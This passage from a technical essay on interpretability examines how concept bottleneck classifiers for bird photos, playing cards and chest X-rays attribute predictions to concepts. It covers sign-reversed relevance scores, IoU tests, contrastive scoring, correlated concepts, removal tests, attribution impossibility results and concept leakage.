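The sum in the denominator no longer cancels, and if it is negative, it reverses every sign. Suppose the features an oriole has add 2 to the sum and the features it lacks subtract 3, making the sum −1. Dividing by −1 gives the present features a total relevance of −2 and the absent ones +3, although the present features were the ones that helped. These are almost exactly the totals in the sequential model's table for the oriole.

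This would explain why the reversal appears only without a sigmoid. With a sigmoid, no concept value is negative, so the sum is much less likely to be negative. It would also explain an exception the team noted. For one misclassified photograph, the joint model without a sigmoid gives present concepts positive relevance, and absent concepts negative relevance or none. If the sum was positive for that photograph, all the signs would switch back together.

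A third photograph has some very large relevances in the same model, including −5.7 for "medium size" and −5.0 for "duck-like shape". The positive relevances add up to more than 40 and the negative ones to less than −40. Dividing by a sum close to zero would inflate every relevance in this way.

Each share is in effect a share of the weights, so concepts with negative weights should have negative shares when most of the total comes from positive weights. But the tables show no negative shares for the oriole in any of the four models, apart from some zeros printed with a minus sign. In the sequential model, 57 of the 112 concepts have a relevance of exactly 0.0 to the precision shown, including four that are clearly present: a white wing, black upperparts, small size and a perching shape. Ordinary training seldom leaves a weight at zero, let alone half of them. The most likely explanation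 is that the software set negative weights to zero before it divided the relevance.

If so, we can't tell from the tables whether the models without a sigmoid rely on absent features. An absent feature can support a class in these models only through a negative weight, and negative weights seem to be missing from the tables. The absent concepts that do appear would have positive weights, so their absence would have lowered the score for "oriole". The sequential model's list supports this reading, because it includes all 14 absent concepts that have a share in the independent model and has the same distinctive features at the top. The two class predictors may therefore weigh the concepts in much the same way, despite their opposite signs.

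The missing weights also affect the models with a sigmoid. Furby and colleagues observed that no concept has negative relevance in these models. But the tables would show 0.0 for a feature that was present and counted against the oriole, so the lack of negative relevance is weak evidence that no such feature exists. Multiplying the trained weights by the raw concept values, without dividing by anything, would answer both questions.

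### Playing cards and chest X-rays

The bird data has one concept list per species and many wrong labels, so Furby built a dataset without these problems. Each image shows three playing cards on a random background. The concepts are the 52 cards of a standard deck, and the class is one of six hands in Three Card Poker, such as a pair or a flush. Each version of the dataset has 10,000 images. One version, Random cards, draws the cards at random, so 5,191 training images show the lowest hand, "high card", and only 20 show a straight flush. Another, Poker cards, balances the six hands. A third, with class-level annotation, uses only 11 cards and always shows the same three for a given hand.

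The card models identify at least 99.8% of concepts and between 96% and 100% of hands correctly. In the models with a sigmoid, relevance falls on the cards predicted as present. The joint model without a sigmoid has the same reversal as the bird models, with negative relevance for cards in the picture and positive relevance for cards that are not there. For comparison, Furby trained a network of the same shape without concept labels. Its 52 middle units have no assigned meaning, and relevance is spread over all of them.

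The X-rays come from CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest images. The concepts are 13 observations, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, and the models use them to predict whether an image has "no findings". Software extracted the training labels from written radiology reports, and Furby counted uncertain mentions as present. The models get about 75% of the concepts and 85% of the classes right. Nearly all 13 concepts have positive relevance, and those predicted as present have the most.

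Furby suggests that the models' low accuracy may explain why relevance is spread so widely. A more direct reason is that absent concepts can have values far enough above 0 to add a substantial amount to the class score. For one X-ray, the joint model gives an enlarged heart a value of 0.16, lung opacity 0.32 and consolidation (filling of the air spaces) 0.39, all of which count as absent. In the bird and card models, most absent concepts have values so close to 0 that they add almost nothing.

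The X-ray task also has a problem that better accuracy would not solve. "No findings" means by definition that every disease on the list is absent. A perfectly confident encoder would give each of these diseases a value of 0, so the basic rule would assign them no relevance, even though their absence makes the class correct.

### Measuring the overlap with the true concepts

To go beyond single images, Furby used intersection over union (IoU), a standard measure of how far two sets overlap:

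IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Here A is the set of concepts that the dataset marks as present. B is the set of concepts whose relevance is at least 10% of the highest relevance in that image. The numerator counts the concepts in both sets, and the denominator counts those in either. A score of 1 means the two sets are identical, and 0 means they share no concepts.

For the oriole in the independent model, the highest relevance is 0.0728, so the cut-off is a tenth of that, 0.00728. All 24 present concepts pass, although black eyes only just do, with 0.0079. No absent concept passes. If the dataset marks the same 24 concepts as present, the IoU is 1.

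Furby averaged the scores over the test images and over repeated training runs. All the models in the table have a sigmoid. For comparison, the last column gives the score an image would get if every concept passed the cut-off, whether present or not.

| Data | Independent | Sequential | Joint | If every concept passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.849 | 0.841 | 0.781 | 0.21 |
| Random cards | 0.991 | 0.935 | not trained | 0.06 |
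| Poker cards | 0.988 | 0.969 | 0.887 | 0.06 |
| Poker cards, class-level | 1.0 | 0.966 | 1.0 | 0.27 |
| X-rays, instance-level | 0.155 | 0.168 | 0.164 | varies |
| X-rays, class-level, 3 present | 0.122 | 0.120 | 0.150 | 0.23 |
| X-rays, class-level, 4 present | 0.177 | 0.168 | 0.219 | 0.31 |
| X-rays, class-level, 5 present | 0.210 | 0.199 | 0.261 | 0.38 |

The bird benchmark is based on 24 present concepts out of 112, the count for the oriole. The card benchmark is based on 3 out of 52, or 3 out of 11 in the class-level version. The network trained without concept labels scored 0.057 on Poker cards, almost exactly the 3-in-52 benchmark, as expected if its relevance is spread over every unit.

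The bird models score far above the benchmark, but most of their result follows from their concept accuracy. With a sigmoid, an absent concept has a value near 0, so it rarely reaches the cut-off. If every concept predicted as present reaches it, the only mismatches between A and B are the encoder's mistakes. The independent model's accuracy of 96.85% means about 3.5 mistakes per photograph. Its IoU would then be 20.5 / 24, or 0.85, if all of them are missed features, and 24 / 27.5, or 0.87, if all are false detections. It scored 0.849. The joint model makes about 5.7 mistakes per photograph, which puts its IoU between 0.76 and 0.81, and it scored 0.781.

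The test on the birds therefore gives little information about how the class predictor weighs the concepts. A model that relied almost equally on all 24 features and one that relied mainly on five could both score 1, as long as the weaker features stayed above 10% of the strongest.

The card results are more informative because the encoders make almost no mistakes, so the joint model's score of 0.887 on Poker cards must come mostly from how its class predictor uses the cards. The model would score about that much if one of the three cards fell below the cut-off in a third of the hands.

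The X-ray scores are low for several reasons. Furby points to the inaccurate concept predictions, and the middling concept values also put absent concepts into B. For an X-ray labelled "no findings", set A is empty or contains only "support devices", such as a pacemaker, so the IoU is zero or close to it unless relevance falls almost entirely on that one concept. The test counts relevance on absent diseases as an error, even though their absence defines the class.

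Furby reports four scores for models without a sigmoid or without concept labels: 0.057 for the unlabelled network, 0.102 for the sequential bird model, 0.248 for the joint bird model and 0.008 for the joint model on Poker cards. Furby takes the low scores as confirmation that models without a sigmoid seldom base a class on the concepts that are present. But B includes only positive relevance, so any photograph with reversed signs gets a low score. For the oriole in the sequential model, no present concept has positive relevance, so the IoU is 0. If a negative denominator reversed the signs, the same error also produced the low scores, and they are not independent support for the finding of reversed signs.

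### Which model to choose

The evidence is thin for Furby's conclusion that independent training is the most effective method. Furby attributes the advantage to the clearer signal that a class predictor gets from true labels of exactly 0 or 1. On the birds, the independent model's IoU is 0.008 higher than the sequential model's over three training runs, and the thesis does not report how much the IoU varied between runs. On the instance-level X-rays, the independent model has the lowest score of the three, and on the class-level X-rays, the joint model has the highest.

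The thesis recommends using a sigmoid in its discussion and chapter summary, but one sentence in the results advises against it. That sentence is probably a mistake, since the IoU scores next to it are much better with a sigmoid.

The case for the sigmoid is weaker if the reversed signs come from the calculation itself, but the sigmoid still makes the scores easier to read because absent concepts receive almost no relevance. It raises species accuracy from 75.35% to 77.28% in the sequentially trained bird model but lowers it from 78.75% to 75.35% in the jointly trained one, so using it in the joint model means giving up some accuracy for more readable scores.

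## Whether a high score means the class depends on that concept

In the five-concept example, yellow underparts account for half of class A's score, but they may not be why the model chose A, because they can add just as much to another class's score. For example, a second class, B, has the same weights as A for yellow underparts (2.0), small size (−0.5) and a blue crown (−2.0), but its weight is 0 for a striped wing and 1.2 for a black throat. For the same photograph, B's score is 2.0 + 0 + 1.2 − 0.5 = 2.7, so A wins by 1.3.

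Yellow underparts add 2.0 to both scores, so setting them to absent lowers A to 2.0 and B to 0.7, and A still wins by 1.3. Setting the striped wing to absent lowers A to 2.5 and leaves B at 2.7, so B wins. The choice between the two classes therefore depends on the striped wing, even though it is only second in A's list.

The same doubt applies to the published scores for the Baltimore oriole. CUB contains three other species of oriole, but Furby and colleagues calculated shares only for the predicted class, so a concept can have one of the largest shares without helping to distinguish the Baltimore oriole from them.

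### Scoring the difference between two classes

A contrastive score measures what a concept added to one class's lead over another. On a linear layer, it is

(wᴬᵢ − wᴮᵢ) × cᵢ

where wᴬᵢ and wᴮᵢ are the two classes' weights for concept i. The striped wing now ranks first with 1.5, the black throat has −0.2, and the other three concepts have 0. The scores add up to the lead of 1.3.

When absent concepts are coded as 0, a concept's contrastive score equals the amount by which one class's lead over the other shrinks when someone sets that concept to absent. If the score is larger than the lead, this change puts the other class ahead. Contrastive scores still need a baseline, as single-class scores do.

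Whether a prediction depends on a concept is also affected by which other classes the model can choose. Suppose the model has a class C whose weights are 0 for yellow underparts, 1.5 for a striped wing and 1.3 for a black throat, and otherwise the same as A's. Its class score is 2.3. Without yellow underparts, A's score would fall to 2.0 and C would win, so yellow underparts matter to the prediction once C is a possible answer.

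| Concept | A alone | A against B | A against C | A against both, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow underparts | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| Striped wing | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Black throat | 1.0 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.24 |
| Small size | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue crown | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 4.0 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.46 |

The last column uses a method that Wang and Wang proposed in 2022 for image heatmaps. It subtracts an average of the rival classes' contributions, weighted by each rival's probability. Here B gets a weight of 0.60 and C gets 0.40. With 200 species, this gives one list instead of 199, and most of the weight goes to the most probable rivals.

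Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated Wang and Wang's experiments. In one, they slightly changed the pixels of ImageNet pictures in the direction given by each kind of score. Changes based on single-class scores mainly raised the class score. Changes based on contrasts with the strongest rival, or with the weighted average, raised the probability and the accuracy.

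They also fine-tuned a network on CUB and selected photographs for which the second most likely species had a probability above 0.1. Counting only the top two species, the first had an average probability of 71.2%. This rose to 74.7% when they blurred everything except the regions that a single-class heatmap marked as favourable to the first species, and to 85.8% when they used the weighted contrast instead. The two methods differed more when they kept the regions favourable to the second species. Its average probability rose from 28.8% to 46.1% with single-class heatmaps and to 75.9% with the weighted contrast. These tests concern regions of a picture, not named concepts, but the same reasoning applies because evidence that two species share doesn't help distinguish them.

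Oikarinen and colleagues make a simple version of this comparison for concepts by drawing the weights of two similar classes, such as "orange" and "lemon", in one diagram, so that a reader can see which concepts are used for both classes and which for only one.

### Single-class scores and the softmax

There is a deeper reason to prefer contrastive scores. The bird models turn class scores into probabilities with the softmax function,

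P(A) = exp(sᴬ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

where the sum runs over all the classes. Suppose someone adds the same number vᵢ to every class's weight for concept i, and does this for each concept. Every class score then rises by the same amount, t = Σᵢ vᵢcᵢ. The numerator and each term of the denominator grow by the same factor, exp(t), which cancels. All the probabilities stay the same for every possible bird, but every single-class contribution changes from wᵢcᵢ to (wᵢ + vᵢ)cᵢ.

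The following three models have only two classes, A and B, and are equivalent in this sense. All three give A a probability of 78.6% for the photograph.

| Change to both classes' weights | Yellow underparts | Striped wing | Black throat | Small size | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 37.5% | 25% | −12.5% | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| −2.0 for yellow underparts | 0% | 75% | 50% | −25% | 2.0 | 0.7 |
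| +3.0 for small size | 28.6% | 21.4% | 14.3% | 35.7% | 7.0 | 5.7 |

The top concept is yellow underparts in the first model, the striped wing in the second and small size in the third. With a suitable choice of v, any present concept could come first. The contrastive scores are the same in all three models, because vᵢ drops out when one class's weight is subtracted from the other's. This argument depends on the softmax. If a class predictor instead uses a sigmoid to give each class its own yes-or-no probability, adding t changes those probabilities.

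*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that adding the same function to every class score can change the scores' gradients arbitrarily without changing the loss. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, demonstrated this on a trained image classifier. They added ten times the total activity at one corner position of the network's last pooling layer to every class score. The classifier's probabilities did not change, and neither did heatmaps computed from them, but heatmaps computed from the class scores now highlighted the top left corner of every picture. Lerma and Lucas write that the problem extends easily to LRP.

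They present this as a way to tamper with a model. How much it matters in a model that hasn't been tampered with depends on how training sets the part of the weights that all classes share. The loss does not depend on that part, so plain gradient descent leaves it at its random starting value. With 200 species, small random starting weights average out to nearly zero for each concept, so a single-class score is close to a contrast with the average species. This fits Eriksson and colleagues' observation that subtracting the plain average of the other classes hardly changed their heatmaps.

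An L2 penalty, which adds the squares of the weights to the training loss, removes the remaining freedom. *Nuclear penalized multinomial regression with an application to predicting at bat outcomes* (2017) shows that under this penalty each variable's weights must average zero over the classes. In the example with A and B, yellow underparts would get a weight of 0 for both classes. The striped wing would get 0.75 for A and −0.75 for B, and the black throat would get −0.1 for A and 0.1 for B. The contributions to A are then half the contrastive scores, and the striped wing ranks first.

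An L1 penalty, which adds the absolute values instead, pushes weights to exactly zero. For each concept, the penalty is smallest when the median weight over the classes is zero, so each score compares the class with a typical one. Oikarinen and colleagues use a penalty that is 99% L1, which leaves between 0.7% and 15% of the weights nonzero. In such a model, a zero weight means that the concept counts the same for this class as for most others.

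Penalties make single-class scores repeatable, but the data do not confirm the version that the penalty selects. *Embedding Foundation Model Predictions in Discrete-Choice Models with Structural Guarantees* (2026) explains, for a related kind of model, that all the equivalent versions fit held-out data equally well, so cross-validation can't choose between them and a small penalty alone determines which one is selected. Statisticians often fix one class's weights at zero instead, as *Fisher Width* (2026) does, which makes every other class's contributions contrasts with that reference class. In each case the single-class score is a contrast, so a user who wants to know why the model chose A over B should ask for the contrast between A and B directly.

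### Concepts that go together

Contrastive scores don't solve the problem of correlated concepts. Suppose every training bird with yellow underparts also has a yellow belly, and vice versa. Class A needs a total weight of 2.0 for the two concepts, but the training data don't determine how to divide it between them.

| Weight for underparts | Weight for belly | Share of underparts | Share of belly |
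|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 25% | 25% |
| 0 | 2.0 | 0% | 50% |
| 5.0 | −3.0 | 125% | −75% |

All four versions give every training bird the same class score, but unlike the models in the softmax example, they differ on some other inputs. If a user sets only the underparts to absent, the class score falls by 2.0, 1.0, 0 or 5.0, depending on the version. Each share is therefore accurate for its own class predictor, but the first version does not show that underparts are a better guide to the species than bellies.

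When two inputs are very similar, how the weight is divided between them again depends on a convention, the choice of penalty. An L2 penalty is lowest when each gets half the weight, as *Improving Deep Learning through Automatic Programming* (2018) notes, because 1² + 1² is less than 2² + 0². An L1 penalty is the same for both of these splits, so if one concept predicts the class slightly better in the training sample, it may get all the weight. A short list of concepts can therefore leave out one that was almost as informative as the top-ranked concept. Oikarinen and colleagues delete a concept if its name is too similar to another's. This removes synonyms, but not features with different names that always occur together.

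Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when two features carry the same information, no method can at once rank all the features, stay faithful to the model and give the same ranking after retraining. For every good model that relies more on the first feature, an equally good one relies more on the second, so a faithful ranking must change between them. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets, and the order of interchangeable features can flip in up to half of all retrainings.

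Much of their evidence comes from decision trees, where a new random seed alone can change the ranking. A linear class predictor with an L2 penalty has a single best set of weights for given training data, so a new seed should make little difference if training converges. A different sample of photographs or a retrained concept encoder could still change the ranking. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores of at least 25 models and reporting ties where the order is unstable. This would take little computation for a class predictor with 22,400 weights, unless each run also retrains the encoder.

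Another remedy is to score related concepts as a group. Underparts and belly together have a 50% share in all four versions in the table. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) makes a similar case for groups, arguing that a single group of correlated features is enough to make feature-by-feature attribution fail, even for very simple functions. Grouping the oriole's concepts would mean reporting one figure for black plumage and one for yellow.

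### When the class predictor is not linear

In a linear layer where absent concepts have the value 0, a concept's contribution to a class equals the amount that class's score would fall without the concept. With a second layer, the two amounts can differ. In the two-layer class predictor described earlier, LRP gives the black throat the highest contribution, 2.0, but removing it lowers the class score by only 1.0.

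The gap can be wider. Consider a class predictor that adds 4 to the class score if a bird has yellow underparts, a striped wing or both:

s = 4 × (1 − ReLU(1 − yellow underparts − striped wing))

For a bird with both features, each concept has a Shapley value of 2, half the total score of 4. Removing either concept alone leaves the score at 4, and removing both lowers it to 0.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that such numbers can reveal little in general. Its theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions sum to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Under mild conditions, Shapley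 values and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

The theorem also has two conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline must include values outside that neighbourhood. Second, the family of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the current value with different straight-line behaviour further away. Neural networks with ReLUs easily meet the second condition.

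An example with one concept shows why these conditions matter. Suppose the concept's value is 0.9 and the baseline is 0. In one model, the class score rises steadily from 0 at the baseline to 1 at 0.9, and continues to rise. In another, the score rises from 0 at the baseline to 2 at 0.5, then falls, passing through 1 at 0.9. A complete method must give the concept an attribution of 1 in both models, because both scores are 1 higher than at the baseline. Yet raising the concept's value slightly would increase the class score in the first model and decrease it in the second.

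Bilodeau and colleagues show that one can always build such pairs, for any attribution and any two kinds of local behaviour. They treat the user's question as a statistical test, for example of whether the output rises or falls with a feature. If all the user has is the attribution, then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where sensitivity and specificity are the rates of correct answers under the two possibilities, each in the worst case. Random guessing achieves equality, so the attribution offers no guaranteed improvement on a coin toss.

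A worst case may not be typical, so the team also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether a feature's attribution showed if the output responded to that feature at all, and which direction of change would raise the output. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods, such as the plain gradient, did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to chance on images.

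The theorem does not apply to the linear class predictors of the bird models. A linear layer has the same slope everywhere, so its slope at the current value also gives the effect of larger changes. Bilodeau and colleagues say that for linear models all the methods recover the effect of a change exactly. If a user changes concept i from cᵢ to cᵢ′, class A's score changes by wᴬᵢ(cᵢ′ − cᵢ) and its lead over class B changes by (wᴬᵢ − wᴮᵢ)(cᵢ′ − cᵢ).

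The two-layer class predictors for cards and X-rays are not exempt from the theorem, at least when their concept values can vary between 0 and 1. The theorem does not strictly cover LRP-0 in networks with constants, because LRP-0's attributions to the concepts need not add up to the required difference. That is no reason to trust LRP-0 more, since it goes wrong in the black throat example. Bilodeau and colleagues advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on changed inputs. They estimate that this could take about 20,000 runs for ten features of a general model. It is far easier with a concept bottleneck model, because the class predictor is small, there are few concepts and most questions concern a change from present to absent.

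### Removal tests

Researchers often check importance scores by removing the highest-scoring items and measuring how far the model's performance falls. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, did this for a bottleneck model with 370 bird concepts. Their model uses a text encoder to derive each class's weights from the class name, and bases a class score on the five concepts that contribute most to it. It is 76.46% accurate on CUB. They compared removing each photograph's top contributors with removing the same number of concepts drawn at random from those with positive contributions.

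| Concepts removed | Accuracy without top contributors | Accuracy without random contributors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.16% | 58.79% |
| 2 | 20.90% | 41.19% |
| 3 | 7.58% | 27.24% |
| 5 | 2.02% | 8.51% |

Concepts with high scores clearly matter to the predictions. The comparison is also demanding, because only about ten concepts contribute to a typical prediction, so a random draw often includes some of the top ones. But removing the top contributor still left 43% of photographs correctly classified, so for many birds that concept did not decide the species by itself.

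Shi and colleagues also kept only the top concepts and removed the rest. With five concepts, accuracy stayed at 76.46%, but this is almost guaranteed in a model that counts only five concepts per class. Comparison with a contrastive ranking would have been more informative than comparison with random choice. In the example with A and B, removing the top contributor never changes the predicted class, while removing one of the three positive contributors at random changes it one time in three.

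*FaCT* (2025) compares several measures of concept importance by deleting concepts from most to least important and tracking the class score, using eight images from each of 50 ImageNet classes. The paper's own measure, which uses the contributions computed by a type of network called B-cos, produced the sharpest drop in both class score and accuracy. It still did best when the few concepts that were active for nearly every image were protected from deletion.

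Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, reject deletion tests for methods that look for concepts inside ordinary networks. They give two reasons. It is unclear how to delete a concept without disturbing others, and deletion can produce internal states that never occur naturally, on which a non-linear network behaves unpredictably. Both objections are weaker for a linear class predictor. *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) proves that setting a concept to 0 is then the same as leaving it out of the model, and a linear function does not become erratic on unusual inputs. (In a model without a sigmoid, 0 still means "undecided" and not "absent".)

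Kumar and Ahuja prefer to check whether a simple weighted sum of the concepts reproduces the model's outputs for all classes, not just the predicted one. A linear class predictor passes this test by construction if the user has the contributions to every class. The contributions to the predicted class alone reproduce only that class's score, which is not enough to show why that score was the highest.

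Furby and colleagues suggested a different test for future work, in which concepts are removed from the input, possibly with a procedure called remove and retrain. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) summarises the reasoning behind this procedure. Performance may fall after a deletion because important content is missing or just because the altered input is unfamiliar to the model. Retraining the model on altered inputs separates the two causes by making such inputs familiar. A later test, ROAD, fills in the deleted regions with plausible content and avoids retraining. Its developers had found that the shape of a deleted region can reveal the class.

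Retraining, however, shows whether other concepts can replace the removed one, not whether the original class predictor used it. If yellow underparts and a yellow belly always occur together, a class predictor retrained without the underparts can move their weight to the belly and lose no accuracy. The underparts would then appear unimportant, even if the original class predictor gave them the whole 2.0.

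In another experiment, Shi and colleagues ranked the 370 bird concepts by how strongly they relate to the class names on average, and kept only the top 100. Accuracy fell to 18.76% when they cut the other concepts out of the trained model, but to 48.08% when they retrained it on the 100. When they kept 200 concepts, accuracy was 48.62% without retraining and 60.16% with it. Retraining for every deletion takes a lot of compute, so *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* estimates the retrained model with influence functions, which approximate how a change in the training data would shift the trained weights.

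All tests that set concept values to zero are limited because they intervene inside the model they are meant to explain, as *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* points out. On a linear layer, the weights that produced the score also determine the result of the removal. The method in that paper instead generates a version of the input without the concept and runs the model on it. For the bird in the example, this would mean editing the stripe out of the wing in the photograph. If the encoder infers the stripe from the rest of the bird, it will still predict a striped wing, and class A will still score highest. The class then depends on the concept value, as the contrastive score indicates, but not on the stripe in the photograph.

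## Whether a concept's name describes what the model detected

A contribution score can describe the class predictor perfectly and still mislead users, because the predictor receives only the concept values. If a model attributes 37.5% of a classification to "striped wing", a user will think the figure refers to the bird's wing, even if the encoder computed the concept's value from the shape of the bill.

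A concept's name can misdescribe its value in two ways. The encoder may compute the value from the wrong part of the image, or the value may carry information beyond the concept, which is called leakage. Either can happen without the other. If an encoder infers striped wings from the bill but always outputs the correct 0 or 1, it uses the wrong part of the image without leaking. Leakage can occur even when the encoder uses only the wing's pixels, if its values also help to tell one striped species from another.

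### Where in the picture a concept comes from

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, drew saliency maps for the concepts in two bird-classification models, one trained jointly and one independently. In both models, the area marked as relevant to "wing pattern" covered the whole bird. For "leg colour", none of the three saliency methods highlighted the leg. Both models predicted these concepts correctly on the photographs, which came from the training set, so measuring concept accuracy would not have revealed the mismatch.

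Furby and colleagues found the same in 2023 with layer-wise relevance propagation. Their heatmaps for a Bewick's wren generally covered the entire bird, and strong relevance, positive or negative, appeared most often at the eyes. Concepts with similar values also had similar heatmaps. In the independent and sequential models, for example, the maps for a brown crown (0.9973) and pointed wings (0.9980) looked alike. The encoder probably used the same image features to predict both.

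They measured how far the strongest point of each heatmap lay from the body part that the concept names. CUB marks body parts with single points, not outlines, so they could not count hits and misses. The distance averaged about 100 pixels for the independent model, in images 299 pixels wide. Two random points in a square of that size are about 156 pixels apart on average, and a bird fills only part of its picture, so a random point on the bird might be about as close. Some of the error may come from the heatmaps. For the same model, Integrated Gradients gave distances about a third longer than LRP did, and Margeloiu and colleagues had already wondered whether existing saliency methods suit concept bottlenecks.

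Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, avoided this doubt by using a different encoder. It processes the photograph in patches of 33 by 33 pixels and takes each concept's value from the patch that matches it best, so the source of the value doesn't have to be estimated. They counted a hit if the distance from that patch to the right body part was within 15% of the diagonal of a box around the bird. With class-level labels, the hit rate was 80% for concepts about the head and 18% for concepts about the body. With instance-level labels, it was 59% for the head and 46% for the body, but only 8% for the tail and 4% for the legs.

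Class-level labels give every image of a species the same list of concepts, which encourages the encoder to rely on the head. The head is a good guide to the species, so an encoder that recognises it can fill in the rest of the list without examining the wings or the tail. When Saralajew and colleagues blurred the body part that a concept names, the concept's value fell by 0.755 for head concepts and by only 0.135 for the others, on a scale from −1 to 1.

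They also found that the two kinds of labels agree on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. An encoder that reported exactly what the annotators saw in each photograph would therefore be about 82% accurate when scored against the class-level labels. The bird models of Furby and colleagues score between 94.87% and 96.85%. The models can score that high only by predicting what is typical of the species, whether or not it is visible, so their high concept accuracy is a warning sign. Annotator errors explain part of the disagreement, but restricting the comparison to labels the annotators were certain about raised the agreement only to 84%.

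A list of contributions may therefore count the same evidence more than once. The Baltimore oriole has 24 present concepts, each with a modest share. If the encoder recognised the species from its head and filled in the list from that, all 24 shares rest on the head alone. "Striped wing" would keep its share even if a branch hid the wing, and a user who noticed this and set the concept to absent would in effect be removing evidence about the head.

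### What the training labels have to do with it

In *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, a follow-up with playing cards and chest X-rays, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) tested whether better training data would solve the problem. In the card images, every labelled card is visible and its position is known. For each concept, they calculated what share of the positive relevance on the three cards fell on the right one. An encoder that didn't distinguish between the cards would score about 33%.

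With instance-level labels, most concepts scored between 70% and 80% on both the Random and Poker cards. A network trained without concept labels scored between 30% and 40%. The same kind of model can find the right region, so the bottleneck design did not cause the bird results.

With class-level labels, most concepts failed the test, although the labels were just as accurate. This version of the data has only six combinations of cards. The two of hearts and the four of hearts appear only in the straight flush, always together, so the encoder cannot learn from training which picture goes with which name. The four of clubs and the four of spades each appear in two hands with different other cards, and the encoder located both correctly. The five of clubs also scored well, but the heatmaps for the five of diamonds and the ten of hearts fell on it too. A concept can therefore score well because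 the encoder uses the same region for several concepts.

For the X-rays, two radiologists had outlined where each finding was visible, and the team measured what share of the image's positive relevance fell inside the outline. The highest average was just under 40%. This figure can't be compared with those for the cards, because an outline may cover a small or a large part of the chest. Almost the same share of negative relevance fell inside the outlines, which makes the result weaker evidence of good localisation.

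The individual heatmaps are more encouraging for instance-level labels. In one X-ray, the relevance for fluid around the lungs and for collapsed lung tissue fell inside the outlines. The relevance for an enlarged heart covered part of the correct area, and the relevance for a support device missed the device. With class-level labels, the heatmaps for all concepts highlighted similar pixels. Even so, class-level models scored higher on "lung opacity", probably for the same reason as with the five of clubs.

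Furby and colleagues conclude that accurate concept labels and a wide variety of concept combinations are both critical. The evidence for variety is stronger, because most concepts still failed on the class-level cards even though the labels were perfect. The evidence for accuracy is less direct, since X-rays differ from playing cards in much more than label quality. In another case, Saralajew and colleagues used instance-level bird labels with varied combinations but noisy labeling, and the encoder found bodies about half the time and tails and legs hardly ever. Furby later added that correlated concepts in the training data make concept predictions more sensitive to unrelated parts of the image.

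### How a concept value can carry the class

Leakage usually works through small differences that rounding would erase. Suppose species A and B both have striped wings, and no other concept on the list separates them. The correct value of "striped wing" is 1 for both. During joint training, the encoder can reduce the class error by outputting 0.95 for birds of species A and 0.75 for birds of species B. Both values count as "present", so concept accuracy remains perfect. The class predictor can then calculate A's lead over B as

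20 × striped wing − 17

which is +2 for a bird of species A and −2 for a bird of species B. Every bird gets the right class.

For a bird of species A, the contribution score attributes the entire lead, apart from the constant, to "striped wing". A user will naturally conclude that A has striped wings and B does not. A contrastive score doesn't prevent this mistake, because it is computed from the same value. If a user sees the stripe on a bird of species B and intervenes by setting the value to 1, the lead becomes +3 and the model wrongly switches to A.

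An independently trained class predictor could not learn this code, because the concept labels it trains on would be identical for the two species. Margeloiu and colleagues demonstrated the difference on the knee X-rays by training models with a single concept. For comparison, they predicted arthritis severity from the true value of that concept. The table gives the root-mean-square error, and its first row shows the range over the ten concepts.

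| Concepts in the model | Joint | Sequential | Independent | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.44–0.50 | 0.56–0.76 | 0.58–0.79 | 0.59–0.80 |
| All ten | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.16 |

In the joint models, one predicted concept value predicted severity almost as well as ten did, and much better than the concept's true value could. The predicted value was in effect a severity grade labeled with the name of one symptom. As the only concept, it would have a contribution score of 100%, but a reader would learn almost nothing about the symptom from that score.

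Leakage also affects the ranking of concepts. For the bird images, Margeloiu and colleagues used Integrated Gradients to measure each concept's importance, then compared it with the concept's importance when the class predictor received the true concept labels. The R² between the two was 0.47 for the sequential model and 0.24 for the joint model, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

Concept values can carry information about other concepts as well as about the class. In the class-level card models, the value for "four of clubs" was enough to predict accurately whether the six and nine of diamonds were present, although these cards never appear in a hand with the four of clubs. Furby and colleagues measured this leakage with the Oracle Impurity Score, which is 0 if the concept values predict one another exactly as well as the true labels predict one another, and 1 if every value can predict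 all the other concepts. The score was 0.26 for the class-level cards, 0.19 for Poker cards and 0.21 for Random cards. These models all used a sigmoid to keep the values between 0 and 1, so limiting the range does not prevent leakage.

A concept embedding model gives the class predictor a vector for each concept but shows the user a single number, so the prediction can depend on information that the number does not contain. Saralajew and colleagues trained such a model with instance-level bird labels. It classified 67.5% of the birds correctly, compared with 52.2% for a linear classifier that had only the displayed numbers. In a version with class-level labels, blurring the part that a concept names changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, while the displayed value fell by only 0.034 on average. A contribution score calculated from the vectors would credit "striped wing" with information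 that is missing from its displayed value.

### Measuring leakage, and whether to remove it

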